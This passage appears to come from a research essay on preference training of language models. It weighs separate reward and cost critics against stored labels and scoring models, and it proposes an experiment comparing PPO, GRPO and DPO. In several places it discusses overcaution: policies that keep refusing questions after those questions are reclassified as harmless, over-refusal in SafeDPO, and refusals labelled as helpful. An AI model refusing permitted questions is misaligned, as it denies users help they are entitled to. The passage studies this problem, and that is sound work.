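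A milder version of this problem could affect single answers. Suppose annotators prefer medical answers that tell the reader to see a doctor, because they expect the visit to prevent harm. DPO makes the model more likely to give that advice. If a hospital later gives the model to its doctors, the advice no longer serves that purpose, but the model is just as likely to give it. Separate helpfulness and harm labels would show that the preference was about safety, but not that it depended on the reader then seeing a doctor. Recording the annotators' reasons would be more useful here than adding a second critic.

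Even with separate critics, the policy's parameters carry no record of which critic shaped its habits. *Shard Theory*, an overview of a theory about how reinforcement forms values, describes reinforcement as strengthening whatever computations led to a reward. Policy updates work in a comparable way. Human habits offer a parallel. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2024) found that habits grew stronger the more often people had chosen an action, and that this kind of habit had little relation to measures based on value.

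If a developer decides that a certain kind of question is no longer dangerous, separate critics allow the combined estimate to change as soon as the cost weight for those questions is set to zero. The policy still refuses until further training changes it. If it answers only one such question in a thousand, training on its own responses will rarely produce an answer to reinforce. SafeDPO's over-refusal may be a related case, in which refusals learned to avoid harm spread to harmless prompts, though simple overgeneralization would also explain it.

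Yudkowsky's essay *Lost Purposes* limits the argument in another way. It observes that people seldom lose track of their own plans, but that purposes often get lost in large organizations, where each person works towards a measure somebody else set. Preference training has a similar division of labour. One team writes the labelling guide, annotators apply it, and other people train the scoring models and the policy. PKU-SafeRLHF illustrates the risk, since its "more helpful" labels often went to safe refusals. Better critics would not have prevented this, but passing on the labelling guide with the data makes it possible for people to notice the problem.

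### Keeping an archive instead of critics

The main argument against worrying about losing critics is that the other records take little space to store. Kim and colleagues used a dataset of about 27,000 pairs of responses, each response at most 512 tokens long. A dataset like that takes up roughly 100 megabytes of text, and separate labels add almost nothing. A scoring model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A critic of the same size needs the same space, but it describes only one stage of the policy, so a full history would need a copy for each stage.

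Other groups can also reuse labels and scoring models. Both LARA and the high-confidence test rely on scoring models trained on separate helpfulness and harm labels that another group published in 2023. LARA's evaluation also used that group's public reward and cost models. Neither project needed the critics from an earlier training run.

The labels and scoring models in such an archive may not be enough to determine how harmful a new kind of answer is. The archive also doesn't show which objective caused a particular update, unless the developer logged the weights and saved checkpoints as well. SACPO shows that even a deleted cost model can be partly recovered from the right pair of checkpoints.

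Losing the critics is a minor inconvenience for developers, who can keep all these records and publish only the policy. It matters most to outside researchers, who can still test the policy's answers for harm but cannot check what "harm" meant in training or how much helpfulness the developer was willing to give up for safety.

### An experiment that would test the value of separate critics

None of the language-model studies described so far trains both a merged and a decomposed system, changes one objective, and measures how quickly each adapts. LARA changes the cost limit without retraining, but it has no merged system for comparison. *Reward Bases* makes this comparison for simple tasks, where the values determine the behaviour directly.

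A suitable experiment would start from one language model, one reward model and one cost model, and train four policies at the same λ:

1. PPO with separate reward and cost critics.
2. PPO with a single critic for r − λc.
3. GRPO on r − λc, with no critic.
4. DPO on labels drawn from r − λc.

The researchers would then change the cost model so that, for instance, questions about medicine doses no longer count as dangerous, and continue training all four policies. They would mainly measure how much further training each policy needs to match a new model trained on the changed objective from the start. They would also check whether the old behaviour persists, by counting refusals of dose questions, and whether safety elsewhere suffers, by looking at answers to questions that still count as dangerous. A second version would change only λ, which is the easiest case for separate critics because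 neither has to learn a new objective.

If the first policy adapted faster than the second, separate critics would have a practical benefit beyond explanation. If the third adapted as fast as the first, separate scoring models would be enough. If all four policies kept refusing dose questions for about equally long, the obstacle would be the policy's own learned behavior, which none of these records removes.
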